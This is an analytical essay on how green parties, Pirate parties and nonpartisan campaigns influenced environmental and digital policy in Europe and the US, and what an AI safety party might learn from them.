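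Some companies may have invested in cleaner equipment too. In *Ecological preferences and the carbon intensity of corporate investment*, Koetter and Noth (2025) examined German manufacturers' investments from 2005 to 2017. Places with more Green voters had fewer carbon-intensive projects and more projects that combined growth with lower emissions. The pattern was stronger in states where the Greens held power. This is also a correlation, and companies with cleaner technology may prefer to invest in such places.

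### How greens can matter from opposition

A small party can influence a government it hasn't joined if the prime minister expects to need it later. *Coalition Prospects and Policy Change* (Kayser and Rehmert, 2020) tested this in nine European countries from 1990 to 2012.

They started with a model of which parties tend to govern together, based on elections in 20 democracies. For each month they treated the latest polls as an election result, estimated the chance of every possible coalition, and added up the chances of those that included the greens.

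This number can change even if nobody switches to or from the greens. Suppose a liberal party that usually governs with the conservatives drops below the threshold for seats (the numbers are invented):

| Possible coalition | Chance before | Chance after |
|---|---|---|
| Conservatives and liberals | 60% | 0% |
| Conservatives and social democrats | 20% | 60% |
| Conservatives and greens | 10% | 20% |
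| Social democrats and greens | 10% | 20% |
| **Any coalition with the greens** | **20%** | **40%** |

The greens' chance of governing has doubled. The conservatives' chance of governing without them has fallen from 80% to 60%, so the conservatives have a reason to drop policies that would make a deal with the greens difficult.

Kayser and Rehmert compared these chances with an index of how strict each country's environmental policies were, based on measures such as pollution taxes, emission limits and support for renewable energy. The index ranged from about 0.6 to 4.1 in their data. A rise of ten percentage points in the greens' chance of governing went with an increase of 0.07 to 0.27 on the index, depending on the statistical model. The greens' poll ratings did not predict how strict policies were, and neither did their chance of governing when the prime minister's party could easily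 govern without them.

Kayser and Rehmert conclude that prime ministers were trying to win over a future coalition partner, since a party worried about losing voters should have responded to the polls. If they're right, green parties can change policy even when their rivals avoid the environment in manifestos.

Once Kayser and Rehmert accounted for the greens' prospects, having greens in the government went with slightly weaker policies, which is harder to explain. They acknowledge that they can't rule out every other factor that changed over time. Their evidence that bargaining power matters is fairly good, but it doesn't show that being in office adds nothing.

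Clegg and Galindo-Gutierrez found more benefit from holding office when they looked at climate-related spending, which averaged about 0.8% of GDP across 27 national governments from 2001 to 2019. Over an electoral term, having greens in the coalition was associated with extra spending of 0.06% to 0.07% of GDP a year, and slightly over 0.08% among European Union members. These increases are about a tenth of the average.

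Within the EU, each additional percentage point of the green vote was also associated with extra climate spending of about 0.02% to 0.04% of GDP. Clegg and Galindo-Gutierrez attribute this to governing parties competing for environmentally minded voters. In the wider group of countries, the link disappeared when they changed how they measured the greens' seats in parliament.

These estimates look more precise than they are. Clegg and Galindo-Gutierrez averaged spending over each term and counted that average once for every year of the term, which turned about a hundred elections into 432 observations. Greens were in government in only 38 of those. It's also unclear when the extra spending began. The paper's text describes a fall in spending in the year after greens joined a coalition, but its table shows a rise.

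An American AI safety party would have little of this bargaining power, because a president doesn't need a coalition partner to take office. The party could gain similar power by winning a few seats in an evenly divided House or Senate. Otherwise it would have to rely on threatening to spoil elections.

### Germany's nuclear exit

The German Greens grew out of the 1970s movement against nuclear power, and closing the country's reactors was one of their founding demands. They entered the federal government in 1998 as junior partners of the Social Democrats. In 2000 the government agreed with the power companies to phase out nuclear energy.

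Germany's coalition government, which included the Greens, passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power. The law banned new plants and limited each existing plant to a fixed amount of electricity, equal to an average operating life of 32 years, according to *The nuclear phase-out in Germany*, a history from BASE, the federal office that oversees nuclear waste. In 2000, the same coalition passed a law that guaranteed fixed prices to producers of renewable electricity.

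Germany's main conservative and liberal parties hadn't accepted the nuclear exit. After they formed a government under Angela Merkel, they extended the reactors' lives in December 2010.

Merkel's government changed its position three months later, after Fukushima. Within three days of the accident, it had ordered a safety review of every plant, and it soon shut the oldest ones. On June 30, 2011, parliament voted to restore the nuclear phase-out. Eight reactors lost their permission to operate, and the rest were to close by the end of 2022.

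Kayser and Rehmert interpret this reversal as a coalition strategy. Merkel's liberal partners had lost nearly ten points in the polls since the 2009 election and were close to the 5% threshold, while the Greens were rising. By Kayser and Rehmert's estimate, the Christian Democrats' chance of governing without the Greens had fallen by about ten points, and nuclear power was a major obstacle to governing with them.

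That can't be the whole explanation, because the liberals were already weak and the Greens already strong in late 2010, when Merkel extended the reactors' lives. The Fukushima accident was probably necessary, and Merkel might have reversed course after it even without a Green party to court. But the Greens had pressed for a nuclear phase-out for three decades and had helped write the 2002 law, so in 2011 parliament could restore that law's limits on each plant's output instead of designing a phase-out from scratch.

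Support from rival parties also helped the policy last. *Nuclear phase-out makes our country safer* (2021), a statement from the economy ministry (BMWK) under the Green minister Robert Habeck, stressed the broad consensus behind the 2011 decision. By 2022 that consensus had weakened. Russia had invaded Ukraine, energy was scarce, and the Greens were governing with the Social Democrats and the liberals.

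DW's *Germany and nuclear power* recounts that the liberals wanted to keep the last three reactors running well into 2024, while Habeck reluctantly agreed to keep two on standby. Chancellor Olaf Scholz, a Social Democrat, settled the dispute by letting all three run until April 15, 2023, when they closed. OSW's *It is official*, an analysis from a Polish research center, notes that this short delay was the only change to the plan, despite the energy crisis and Germany's more ambitious climate goals.

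By then climate change had become the Greens' best-known cause, and they were closing plants that emit almost no carbon dioxide while the country still burned coal. World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Germany*, from an industry body, puts the capacity of the last three reactors at 4 gigawatts. Running 90% of the time, they would produce about 32 million megawatt-hours a year. A rough calculation shows what replacing that electricity could mean for emissions:

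from coal: 32 million × 0.9 tonnes ≈ 29 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year

from gas: 32 million × 0.4 tonnes ≈ 13 million tonnes a year

That would be about 2% to 4% of Germany's annual emissions, and the reactors that closed earlier would add to it. But the actual increase could be smaller. If the exit led Germany to build wind and solar farms sooner, those farms replaced some of the lost electricity without emissions. The EU also limits total emissions from power plants by issuing a fixed number of permits, so when German plants use more of them, plants elsewhere have to use fewer.

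People also disagree about whether closing the plants was worth the extra emissions. In late March 2023, the Green environment minister, Steffi Lemke, defended the closures on safety grounds, calling the risks of nuclear power "ultimately uncontrollable," DW reported. Someone who is very concerned about a reactor accident or about storing radioactive waste may find a few percent more emissions acceptable.

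An AI safety party could face a similar conflict. If it won its first supporters by promising to stop data centers, it would struggle to drop that promise later, even if the government needed large data centers of its own to test dangerous models.

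## What happened when digital rights entered party politics

The Pirate parties resemble a possible AI safety party more than the greens do. They took up a technical subject that older parties had neglected and in which large companies had a lot of money at stake. Rick Falkvinge, a Swedish entrepreneur, founded the first one in January 2006 to oppose restrictions on file sharing, which mostly meant copying music and films over the internet without paying. It soon campaigned for online privacy as well, and activists in dozens of countries started their own Pirate parties.

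Most of them never won a seat in a national or state parliament. These are the main results of the ones that did best:

| Election | Date | Share of vote | Seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden, European Parliament | June 2009 | 7.1% | 1 |
| Sweden, national | September 2010 | 0.7% | 0 |
| Germany, Berlin | September 2011 | 8.9% | 15 |
| Germany, Saarland | March 2012 | 7.4% | 4 |
| Germany, Schleswig-Holstein | May 2012 | 8.2% | 6 |
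| Germany, North Rhine-Westphalia | May 2012 | 7.8% | 20 |
| Germany, federal | September 2013 | 2.2% | 0 |
| Iceland, national | October 2016 | 14.5% | 10 |
| Iceland, national | November 2024 | 3.0% | 0 |
| Czechia, national | October 2017 | 10.8% | 22 |
| Czechia, national, in an alliance | October 2021 | 15.6% (whole alliance) | 4 |
| Czechia, national | October 2025 | 9.0% | 18 |

### How the Pirates rose

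The Swedish Pirate Party won its votes cheaply in the 2009 European Parliament election. Aylott and Rosén Sundström (2009), in *The European Parliament Election in Sweden, June 2009*, put the party's campaign budget at around 500,000 kronor, against 25 million for the Social Democrats. That is about 70,000 kronor per percentage point of the vote for the Pirates and 1 million for the Social Democrats, who won 24.6%.

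Events in the news won the Pirates much of their support. In 2008 the government struggled to pass a law giving a defense agency new powers of internet surveillance. In April 2009 a new law let copyright holders get data from internet providers to track down file sharers. EDRi's *More voices in the EP for digital rights* (2009) attributes the Pirates' success to two events, including this law. Also in April, a Stockholm court sentenced four men to a year in jail for running The Pirate Bay, a file-sharing site. The Local (2009) reported that the party's membership shot up after the verdict.

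The German Pirates won only 2.0% in the 2009 federal election but later entered four state parliaments within eight months. Heitmann (2011), in *How Germany's Pirates might sink the mainstream parties*, described a poll that put them at 7% nationally and worried the Social Democrats and Greens, who seemed unable to win a majority together any longer. In the end, the Pirates did not cost them a majority at the 2013 election. The two parties won a combined 34.1%, according to the Federal Returning Officer's *Official final result of the 2013 Bundestag Election* (2013). Adding every Pirate vote would have brought them to 36.3%, still behind the Christian Democrats' 41.5%.

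In Iceland, the Pirates campaigned for direct democracy and a new constitution. They were already leading the polls when the Panama Papers, a leak of records on offshore companies, brought down the prime minister in April 2016. One poll that month gave them 43%, about three times their share of the vote in the October election.

The Czech Pirates have held seats in their national parliament since 2017, despite two setbacks. In 2021 they ran jointly with a party of mayors. The alliance won 37 seats, but the Pirates got only four of them because voters used preference votes to move the mayors' candidates up the list. The Pirates joined the government anyway, and their leader, Ivan Bartoš, took charge of digital services. In 2024 a new online system for building permits failed badly, the party fell from 99 regional council seats to 3, and the prime minister dismissed Bartoš. The Pirates left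 the government and chose a new leader. In the parliamentary election a year later, they won 9% of the vote and 18 seats, two of which went to Greens on their list.

Bartoš's dismissal shows how holding office can endanger a party's reputation on its own issue. Voters who cared about digital government now had a specific reason to doubt that the Pirates could run it. A party that promised safe AI would face the same risk if its minister set up a testing agency that didn't work.

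### Why most of them declined

The Swedish result looks like a reaction to a passing event. The Pirates lost nine-tenths of their vote share within 15 months of the European election, as the trial faded from the news.

But the Pirates were also moving from a European election to a national one, and people are more willing to experiment when they aren't choosing a government. Something similar had recently happened to the June List, a Swedish party that opposed giving the European Union more power. It won three European seats in 2004, won none in the 2006 national election, and lost all three European seats in 2009. So the Pirates would probably have done much worse in 2010 even if the trial had stayed in the news.

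This explanation fits Germany less well. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former US intelligence contractor, revealed mass surveillance by American and allied agencies. Germans were furious, and the federal election was three months away. Both the issue and the timing strongly favored the Pirates, yet their vote share was just 0.2 percentage points higher than in 2009.

By then the party had a reputation for infighting. Two of its best-known politicians were attacking each other in public in early 2013, and members argued over how much power to give their leaders. *Pirate politics between protest movement and the parliament* examines similar conflicts between radicals and reformers through interviews with party members in Sweden, the US and Germany. Many members wanted a party without a conventional hierarchy, which made arguments hard to settle. Luxembourg's Pirates had an internal crisis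 in 2024.

Infighting probably hurt the German Pirates, but it doesn't fully explain their decline. Their poll ratings were already falling in the summer of 2012, before the worst of the infighting, and losing support gives party members more to fight about. In *Analyse zur Bundestagswahl 2013*, written for the party, Pfeilsticker (2013) noted that the Pirates won about 950,000 votes but needed around 2.2 million to pass the 5% threshold. When a party is that far short, sympathizers have a good reason to vote for someone else.

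The Berlin Pirates already wanted free public transport and a basic income when they won 8.9%, and the Icelandic and Czech parties had broad programs too. This timing is evidence against another explanation, that the Pirates lost their identity by taking positions on everything. Kies and Dumont (2025) found that support for Luxembourg's Pirates came mostly from protest voters. Supporters who did vote on issues cared more about giving citizens a direct say in politics than about the party's original digital causes.

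A wider program therefore seems to have helped the Pirates win votes, but it also made those votes weaker evidence that voters wanted digital rights. The same might happen to Kuperman's centrist AI safety party.

The Pirates also depended on people who often don't vote. Zulianello, in *Mobilizing young voters*, compared 11 countries where Pirate parties ran in European elections and linked their results to low turnout among young adults. Sweden had a record 600,000 or so first-time voters in 2009. The head of the polling institute Sifo told The Local (2009) that the Pirates had mainly mobilized people who normally stayed home. If he was right, the established parties had lost fewer voters to the Pirates than their 7.1% vote share suggests, and had less reason to win them back.

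### Did other parties adopt the Pirates' positions?

The remaining explanation for the decline is co-optation, in which established parties adopt a newcomer's positions. In Sweden this seemed to start before the 2009 vote, during a campaign in which file sharing and online privacy may have been the biggest issues. Most of the established parties expressed concern for artists and other creators, but none dared to oppose the Pirates outright. Marita Ulvskog, who headed the Social Democrats' list, predicted that her party would become more sympathetic to file sharing to avoid criminalizing a generation.

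Swedish law did not change as the Pirate Party wanted. Sweden never legalized the file sharing the party defended, and in 2012 parliament, with the Social Democrats' support, required phone and internet companies to store data about their customers' communications for the police.

German parties responded too. Techdirt's *The Pirate Party Effect* (2011) reported that the Greens were rushing to draw up digital policies to keep their voters. In 2014 the federal parliament, where the Pirates held no seats, created a permanent committee on digital affairs.

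German parties fitted digital policy into the priorities they already had, according to *German digital policy after the Bundestag election* (2025), which sums up research on party manifestos and comes from HIIG, a Berlin internet research institute. The Christian Democrats wrote mainly about the economy, and the Greens connected digital policy to the environment and social policy. König (2018), in *Positions on digital policy in the German party system*, covered the federal elections of 2009, 2013 and 2017. König and Siewert (2021), in *Digitalpolitik der Parteien zur BTW 2021*, searched manifestos for 87 keywords and found that digital policy had become clearly more important since the 2013 election. The parties shared a core of topics but stressed different ones.

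One of the 87 keywords was "Industrie 4.0," a German term for connecting factory machines to computer networks. A party could therefore raise its count by promising subsidies to manufacturers, even while supporting stricter copyright enforcement and more surveillance. The count measures attention to the whole digital economy, but the Pirates cared about only part of it.

The timing also makes it hard to credit the Pirates with the growing attention to digital issues. It kept growing after 2013, when they no longer threatened other parties, and by then every party had to say something about broadband, automation and online business. Most of this growth also came too late to have caused the Pirates' defeat in 2013. The Greens' new policies might have contributed to that defeat, but the Greens lost votes in the same election.

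On digital rights, German governments often did the opposite of what the Pirates wanted. The Christian Democrats and Social Democrats passed a new law on storing communications data in 2015. In their 2018 coalition agreement, they said it would be disproportionate to require upload filters, which check users' files for copyrighted material. A year later, their government voted for an EU copyright directive that critics said would make such filters unavoidable.

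The best counterexample is the repeal of a 2009 law that would have made internet providers block websites showing child sexual abuse. Opponents feared it would lead to general censorship, and about 134,000 people signed a petition against it. The Pirates grew quickly during the dispute and won their 2.0% that September. The liberal Free Democrats then joined the government and insisted on suspending the law, and parliament repealed it in 2011. The Pirates may have added to the pressure, but the Free Democrats had their own record on civil liberties, and the petition would have existed without the Pirates.

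*European Pirate Parties and the Politics of Communication* (2015) credits Pirate parties with setting the agenda for public debate on digital rights in many European countries for almost ten years. That is believable, but the German and Swedish laws give much less support to the claim that other parties adopted the Pirates' positions. If big parties treated an AI safety party the same way, they might add a chapter on AI to their manifestos that covers training courses and cheaper electricity for data centers rather than safety.

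### Activists who kept their distance

Digital rights campaigners could use a party without joining it. For *Niche Parties and Social Movements*, Blings (2018) interviewed 74 leaders of Green and Pirate parties and of the environmental and digital movements in Germany and Sweden. The movement groups insisted they were nonpartisan, because close ties to one small party would make it harder to lobby governments and recruit other parties' supporters. The small parties still worked hard to stay close to the movements.

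Blings describes three ways digital rights entered party politics. Movement groups held protests and published comparisons of the parties before elections, which helped whichever party agreed with them most. Some people belonged to both a party and a movement group and carried ideas between them. For example, the German Pirates adopted an electoral reform from the group Mehr Demokratie because some Pirates were members. Party leaders also asked activists for advice or copied their published positions to avoid a quarrel.

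The arrangement gave activists some power over the party. Before the 2013 election, a German anti-nuclear group wanted the Greens to demand a faster phase-out. It commissioned a poll showing that Green voters overwhelmingly agreed and published the result in a newspaper that many of those voters read. The poll was probably harder for the Greens to ignore than it would have been for a party with several causes, because they advertised themselves as the only anti-nuclear party.

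The interviewees had an interest in describing their groups as independent, and Blings didn't measure how many votes the protests or scorecards changed. The digital movement held its annual march against surveillance in Berlin about two weeks before the 2013 election, and the Pirates still got only 2.2% of the vote. But the interviews suggest that campaigners don't have to choose once and for all between a party and nonpartisan work. A group could score every candidate's position on AI testing, and an AI safety party could benefit from a good score without the group endorsing it.

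### The protest against SOPA and PIPA

The digital rights movement won its most famous American victory without a political party. It defeated two bills introduced in Congress in 2011: the Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA) in the House and the PROTECT IP Act (PIPA) in the Senate. The bills would have let the Justice Department get court orders against foreign websites accused of piracy. Internet providers would have had to block the sites, search engines to stop linking to them, and payment companies to stop processing their payments.

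Film studios, record companies and the US Chamber of Commerce supported the bills, as did many politicians in both parties. Google, Facebook and other internet companies opposed them, along with civil liberties groups and a smaller number of politicians from both parties.

On January 18, 2012, the English-language Wikipedia shut down for 24 hours and showed visitors a page about the bills. Google covered its logo with a black bar and collected over 7 million signatures against them. About 8 million people used Wikipedia's page to look up their representatives. Within a day, the number of members of Congress publicly opposed to the bills rose from 31 to 101, while declared supporters fell from 80 to 65. Two days after the blackout, leaders in both chambers postponed the bills, and Congress never took up either one again.

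Voters couldn't rely on their party identity to decide what to think about SOPA, so politicians who switched sides weren't conceding to the other party. They also had little to gain by continuing to support the bill, since few voters were demanding tougher action against foreign pirate sites.

But the protesters had an advantage that AI safety campaigners lack. The companies that opposed the bills owned websites people used every day, and could reach tens of millions of Americans for free. The nearest equivalent now would be an AI company using its chatbot to ask users to support regulation. Many users would suspect the company of writing rules to suit itself, and other AI companies could use their own products to oppose the regulation.

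### ACTA and the Pirates' two votes

The Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA) was a test of whether having a party inside parliament made any difference. The US, Japan, the European Union and several other governments had negotiated the treaty largely in secret. It set common standards for enforcing copyrights and trademarks, and critics feared it would push internet providers to police their customers.

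The EU and most of its member states signed the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA) in January 2012, a week after the SOPA blackout. Tens of thousands of people protested in Poland, and Prime Minister Donald Tusk suspended ratification. Demonstrations spread to cities across Europe in February. On July 4 the European Parliament rejected ACTA by 478 votes to 39, with 165 abstentions.

The Swedish Pirates held two of the 754 seats. Their votes made no difference, since ACTA would have lost even if everyone who abstained had supported it:

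39 + 165 = 204 votes, against 478

They could have mattered earlier, in committee. One of the two, Amelia Andersdotter, drafted the industry committee's opinion, which recommended rejecting the treaty and passed by 31 votes to 25. The opinion would have failed if three supporters had switched sides. But other committees also recommended rejection, including the trade committee, which had the main responsibility. David Martin, a British Labour member, led the work there and came out against the treaty in April, after the protests.

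The Pirates contributed expertise and helped keep their colleagues' attention on the subject, but Parliament would very probably have rejected ACTA without them. The protests and the opposition of much larger political groups seem to have mattered far more. The Pirates' 2009 success may have made some of those groups more careful about internet policy. Researchers could test this by checking whether members from Sweden and Germany, where Pirates had won seats, turned against ACTA earlier than members of the same groups from other countries.

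The Pirates also owed much of their influence to the Lisbon Treaty, which reorganized the EU and which they had campaigned against in 2009. The treaty gave Sweden extra seats in the European Parliament, one of which went to Andersdotter, and gave the Parliament the power to veto trade agreements such as ACTA.

### Net neutrality

Politicians divided by party over net neutrality even though voters didn't. Net neutrality is the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike, without blocking or slowing some websites or charging others for faster delivery. Large telephone and cable companies opposed strict rules, while many internet companies supported them.

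In a University of Maryland survey in December 2017, 83% of voters opposed repealing the net neutrality rules, including 75% of Republicans. The researchers had first shown them arguments from both sides, so the voters were not just reacting to appealing wording.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates communications, has five members, and no more than three can come from the president's party. That usually lets a new president change the majority:

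| Date | What happened | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| February 2015 | FCC adopted strict rules | 3–2, Democrats in favor |
| December 2017 | FCC repealed them | 3–2, Republicans in favor |
| April 2024 | FCC restored them | 3–2, Democrats in favor |
| January 2025 | A federal appeals court struck them down | Three judges, unanimous |

The appeals court held that the FCC had no authority under existing law to impose the rules. Congress could have given it that authority. In 2018 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to undo the repeal, with three Republicans joining the Democrats, but the House never voted on it.

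President Obama may have worsened the partisan division over net neutrality. In November 2014 he publicly urged the FCC to adopt strict rules, and Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, called net neutrality "Obamacare for the Internet." But Obama didn't create the division, since most Democrats and most Republicans had already taken opposite sides in a 2006 House vote. Republicans' general dislike of regulation and the telephone companies' lobbying also predated his statement.

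Republican politicians could ignore most of their own voters on net neutrality because very few of those voters would have switched to a Democrat over the issue. This is another example of the gap between opinion and salience. Broad support didn't keep net neutrality out of party conflict, so it may not keep AI safety out either.

Supporters did keep net neutrality in California, which passed its own law in 2018, and the courts let the law stand. When the FCC repealed its own rules, it tried to stop states from writing such laws, but a federal court found that it couldn't ban them all in advance. State AI laws could provide a similar fallback, which is one reason campaigners fight so hard over preemption.

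### Stopping a law and passing one

Net neutrality was a harder goal for digital rights campaigners than stopping SOPA, PIPA and ACTA, so party politics may not explain why they lost that fight and won the nonpartisan ones. SOPA, PIPA and ACTA would have imposed new rules, and opponents only had to stop them. Net neutrality's supporters needed the government to adopt a rule and keep it for years, which would have been harder even if both parties had been friendly.

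In 2015, after Snowden's revelations, Congress passed the USA Freedom Act, which ended the National Security Agency's bulk collection of Americans' phone records. It passed the House by 338 to 88 and the Senate by 67 to 32, with votes from both parties. So Congress can restrain a powerful institution on a technical subject without dividing along party lines. But the law that the government used to justify the collection was about to expire, and the agency's defenders risked losing more if Congress did nothing. AI safety campaigners rarely have a similar deadline to use as leverage.

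Supporters of AI regulation have been in a similar position once, when they only had to stop a proposed ban on state AI regulation, which the Senate removed from the 2025 budget bill. To get a licensing system for advanced AI, they would need the government to adopt a new policy, as net neutrality's supporters did.

AI risk has a good deal in common with digital rights. Both subjects are technical and change faster than legislatures usually act, and both have large companies on more than one side. With either subject, a dramatic event can bring in people who had never thought about it.

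The Pirates mostly defended things that people were already doing and enjoying, so a file sharer knew what a new law might take away from her. AI safety campaigners have a harder time recruiting protesters because they want to restrict products that many people like, in order to prevent a disaster that hasn't happened. But concern about AI extends well beyond the young internet users on whom the Pirates relied. It also has more ways to grow, since each more capable AI system could cause new incidents, while a court case about one website eventually ends.

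The harm from a gap in regulation could also be harder to reverse for AI than for net neutrality. After the repeal took effect in June 2018, the US had no federal net neutrality rules for years, and providers could slow or block traffic in much of the country. If they had abused this, a later government could have ordered them to stop. If an AI company published a dangerous model for anyone to download during a similar gap, a later government could not recover every copy.

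## What partisanship did to US environmental policy

Both American parties supported environmental protection when Congress passed most of the laws that still govern it. Only one House member and no senators voted against the Clean Air Act of 1970, and Richard Nixon, a Republican, signed it. Congress strengthened the act in 1990 by votes of 401 to 25 in the House and 89 to 10 in the Senate, and another Republican, George H. W. Bush, signed the new law. In 1992 the Senate approved the UN's framework treaty on climate change without recording how each senator voted.

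Republicans then turned against the movement, so its record before and after that change can be compared. The same comparison isn't possible for the greens and the Pirates, who were parties from the start.

### How far the parties moved apart

Since the 1970s the General Social Survey has asked Americans whether the government spends too much, too little or about the right amount on the environment. The sociologists Aaron McCright, Chenyang Xiao and Riley Dunlap analyzed the answers from 1974 to 2012. In 1990 more than 70% of both Democrats and Republicans supported more spending, according to AI Impacts' *Was Partisanship Good for the Environmental Movement?*. Over the next two decades Democrats' support stayed about the same, while Republicans' fell sharply. According to the sociology website The Society Pages, there had always been a gap between the parties, but it started to grow substantially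 only after 1990.

That year was an unusually good one for environmentalists. Konisky, Milyo and Richardson say in *Environmental Policy Attitudes* that support for environmental spending peaked in the late 1980s, probably in reaction to Ronald Reagan's cutbacks. Some decline was therefore likely whatever campaigners did. But a fading reaction to Reagan wouldn't explain why Republicans' support kept falling for so long while Democrats' held up.

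Gallup has asked since 1997 when the effects of global warming will begin. Dunlap, McCright and Yarosh (2016), in *The Political Divide on Climate Change*, give the share in each party who said they already had:

| Year | Republicans | Democrats | Gap in points | Whole public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 48% | 52% | 4 | 48% |
| 2001 | 49% | 61% | 12 | 54% |
| 2008 | 42% | 76% | 34 | 61% |
| 2010 | 29% | 70% | 41 | 50% |
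| 2016 | 41% | 75% | 34 | 59% |

Politicians moved even further apart. The League of Conservation Voters (LCV), an environmental group, has scored members of Congress since 1970. A member who takes its side on every vote it selects scores 100. Dunlap and colleagues describe the early difference between the parties as modest. Eos' *Environmental Ratings Lowest Ever for Congressional Republicans* reported that by 2017 Republican senators averaged 1 and Democratic senators 93. In LCV's *National Environmental Scorecard* (2025), Democratic leaders averaged 97 in the Senate and 99 in the House for 2025, and Republican leaders averaged 2 and 0. Cama (2026), in *Greens look to midterms with congressional scorecard*, counted 118 Democrats with perfect scores.

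These scores exaggerate the divide. LCV normally leaves out measures that both parties support, and its 2025 list included votes on nominees and voter registration that had little to do with the environment. But LCV would have had to change its choice of votes enormously for that alone to turn a modest gap into one of more than 90 points.

### Heninger's explanation

Jeffrey Heninger wrote a history of this split for AI Impacts, a group that researches the effects of advanced AI, and drew lessons from it for AI safety campaigners. He thinks the split wasn't inevitable. *Environmentalism's Partisanship* summarizes his argument that climate scientists and environmentalists sought Democratic allies in the 1980s and early 1990s and neglected Republicans who were still receptive, which gave fossil fuel companies a chance to ally with Republicans.

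Heninger argues that wanting a smaller government didn't make Republicans bound to oppose environmentalists. Reagan wanted a smaller government, yet his administration backed the Montreal Protocol and helped set up the UN's climate science panel. The party's general philosophy changed little over the next twenty years, so Heninger looks to particular people's decisions to explain the party's shift.

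As a young congressman, Al Gore led hearings against Reagan's cuts to climate research. After the drought and heat waves of 1988, environmental groups made global warming a main priority, partly because it connected their separate campaigns on forests, energy and air pollution. In 1992 Bill Clinton chose Gore as his running mate, and the Sierra Club and other groups endorsed the ticket.

Clinton then proposed a tax on energy, measured in British thermal units (BTUs). It exempted wind and solar power but covered nuclear and hydroelectric plants, which emit almost no carbon dioxide, so it was a poor way to fight climate change. Industries asked for exemptions, and each one that Clinton granted encouraged others to ask. The House passed the tax in 1993, but the Senate would not pass it, and Congress settled for a small increase in the gasoline tax. Voting for the BTU tax hurt many Democrats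 in the 1994 elections, when Republicans won the House, although gun control and Newt Gingrich's national campaign also hurt them.

The second defeat was over the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to limit greenhouse gas emissions. In July 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 that the US shouldn't sign a climate treaty that limited rich countries' emissions but not developing countries'. That December Gore flew to Kyoto to rescue the negotiations, but the resulting treaty limited only rich countries' emissions. The administration signed it but never sent it to the Senate. In surveys before and after the debate, total support for action didn't change, but strong Democrats moved toward the administration's policy and strong Republicans moved away from it.

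Opponents were organizing at the same time. In 1989 fossil fuel and manufacturing companies founded the Global Climate Coalition, which spent tens of millions of dollars on advertising and political contributions. In 1991 the Marshall Institute became the first major conservative think tank to publish doubts about climate change. Most other major conservative think tanks took no public position until about 1996, and Heninger thinks environmentalists could have won some of them over.

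### Was the split avoidable?

In a mock peer review, one critic said Heninger's report deserved rejection. The critic accepted that the parties had split and found it somewhat compelling that Clinton and Gore were partly to blame, but saw hardly any evidence about what environmental groups had chosen to do, and none that they had worked only with Democrats.

The critic is right about that last point. The Environmental Defense Fund, one of the largest environmental groups, helped Bush's White House design the tradable pollution permits in the 1990 Clean Air Act amendments. Republicans were willing to work with environmentalists, as Heninger says, but this successful partnership didn't prevent the split.

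Endorsements alone don't explain it either. The Sierra Club had already endorsed Walter Mondale against Reagan in 1984, yet Republican voters' support for environmental spending rose during the rest of the decade.

The critic also asked what environmentalists should have done differently, and doubted that they could have produced a Republican Al Gore. Prominent Republicans did later support climate laws. Senator John McCain cosponsored a bill to cap national emissions, and Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger introduced a similar system in California, but their party continued to turn against such laws. They may have acted too late, since the parties were already far apart, but their failure counts against the hope that one or two champions can keep a party's support.

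The critic's own theory is that environmentalists and fossil fuel companies were always going to clash once climate policy threatened the companies' profits, which first happened in the 1990s. A power plant could comply with the acid rain rules by burning cleaner coal or installing filters, but cutting carbon dioxide meant burning less coal. AI campaigners could face a similar clash with AI companies if they moved from calling for incident reports to calling for a ban on superintelligence.

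Heninger can reply that the clash didn't have to follow party lines, since fossil fuel companies had leaned only slightly toward the Republicans before 1990. But if the companies had kept strong allies in both parties, the parties might have blocked climate laws together. The Senate's unanimous vote before Kyoto was also bipartisan.

### Industry, sorting and Democratic messengers

Dunlap and colleagues put much of the blame on organized denial by fossil fuel companies, business groups, conservative think tanks and media, and a few scientists who disputed the evidence. After Barack Obama's election in 2008, groups tied to the Tea Party, a conservative protest movement with wealthy backers, turned public anger against climate legislation. By 2014, 70% of Republicans but only 17% of Democrats thought the news exaggerated global warming.

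The timing of the partisan gap fits the think tanks' influence better than the industry's advertising. The Global Climate Coalition had existed for eight years when Gallup found a gap of only 4 points, and the gap nearly tripled between 2001, when the coalition disbanded, and 2008. Think tanks began publishing large amounts of skeptical material in 1996 and 1997, just before the gap opened. But the fight over Kyoto happened at the same time, so the timing can't show whether it or the think tanks mattered more.

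The gap could also grow without anyone changing their mind about the environment. Suppose 70 of 100 Republicans and 70 of 100 Democrats want more environmental spending. If 20 of the Republicans who want it swap parties with 20 Democrats who don't, support falls to 50% among Republicans and rises to 90% among Democrats. Political scientists call this party sorting, and it was happening on many issues in these decades.

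Sorting alone would leave total support unchanged, at 140 of 200 people in this example. In the General Social Survey, total support fell because Republicans' support dropped and Democrats' didn't rise enough to offset it. The environment also divided the parties more than most subjects did. *A Cooling Climate for Change* (Guber 2013) compared Gallup polls from 1990, 2000 and 2010. By 2010, the gap between the parties in concern about the environment was about as large as their gap on illegal immigration, and their gap on global warming was about twice as large.

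Republicans may also have been reacting to the Democrats who warned them about climate change. *Party Cues in the News* (Merkley and Stecula, 2020) compared a measure of climate skepticism, built from nearly 200 polls, with a software analysis of news coverage from the same years. Changes in skepticism, including among Republicans, were associated with party leaders' messages in the news, especially those from Democrats. Merkley and Stecula favor the explanation that Republicans who kept hearing Democratic leaders call for climate action came to see it as the other side's cause and reacted against it. They also tested party messages in an experiment with 3,000 Americans, which is better evidence of cause and effect than the polls.

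An essay from the Breakthrough Institute, an environmental think tank that often criticizes mainstream environmentalists, draws the same lesson. It argues that conservatives heard far more warnings about climate change from politicians they disliked than the usual story about denial implies. *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)* (Tesler, 2017) supports part of this. Conservatives who followed the news closely were more skeptical about climate change, but following the news made no difference to their views on evolution, which politicians seldom campaign on. This shows that political rhetoric influenced conservatives' views, but not whether Democrats' warnings or Republicans' denials had more influence.

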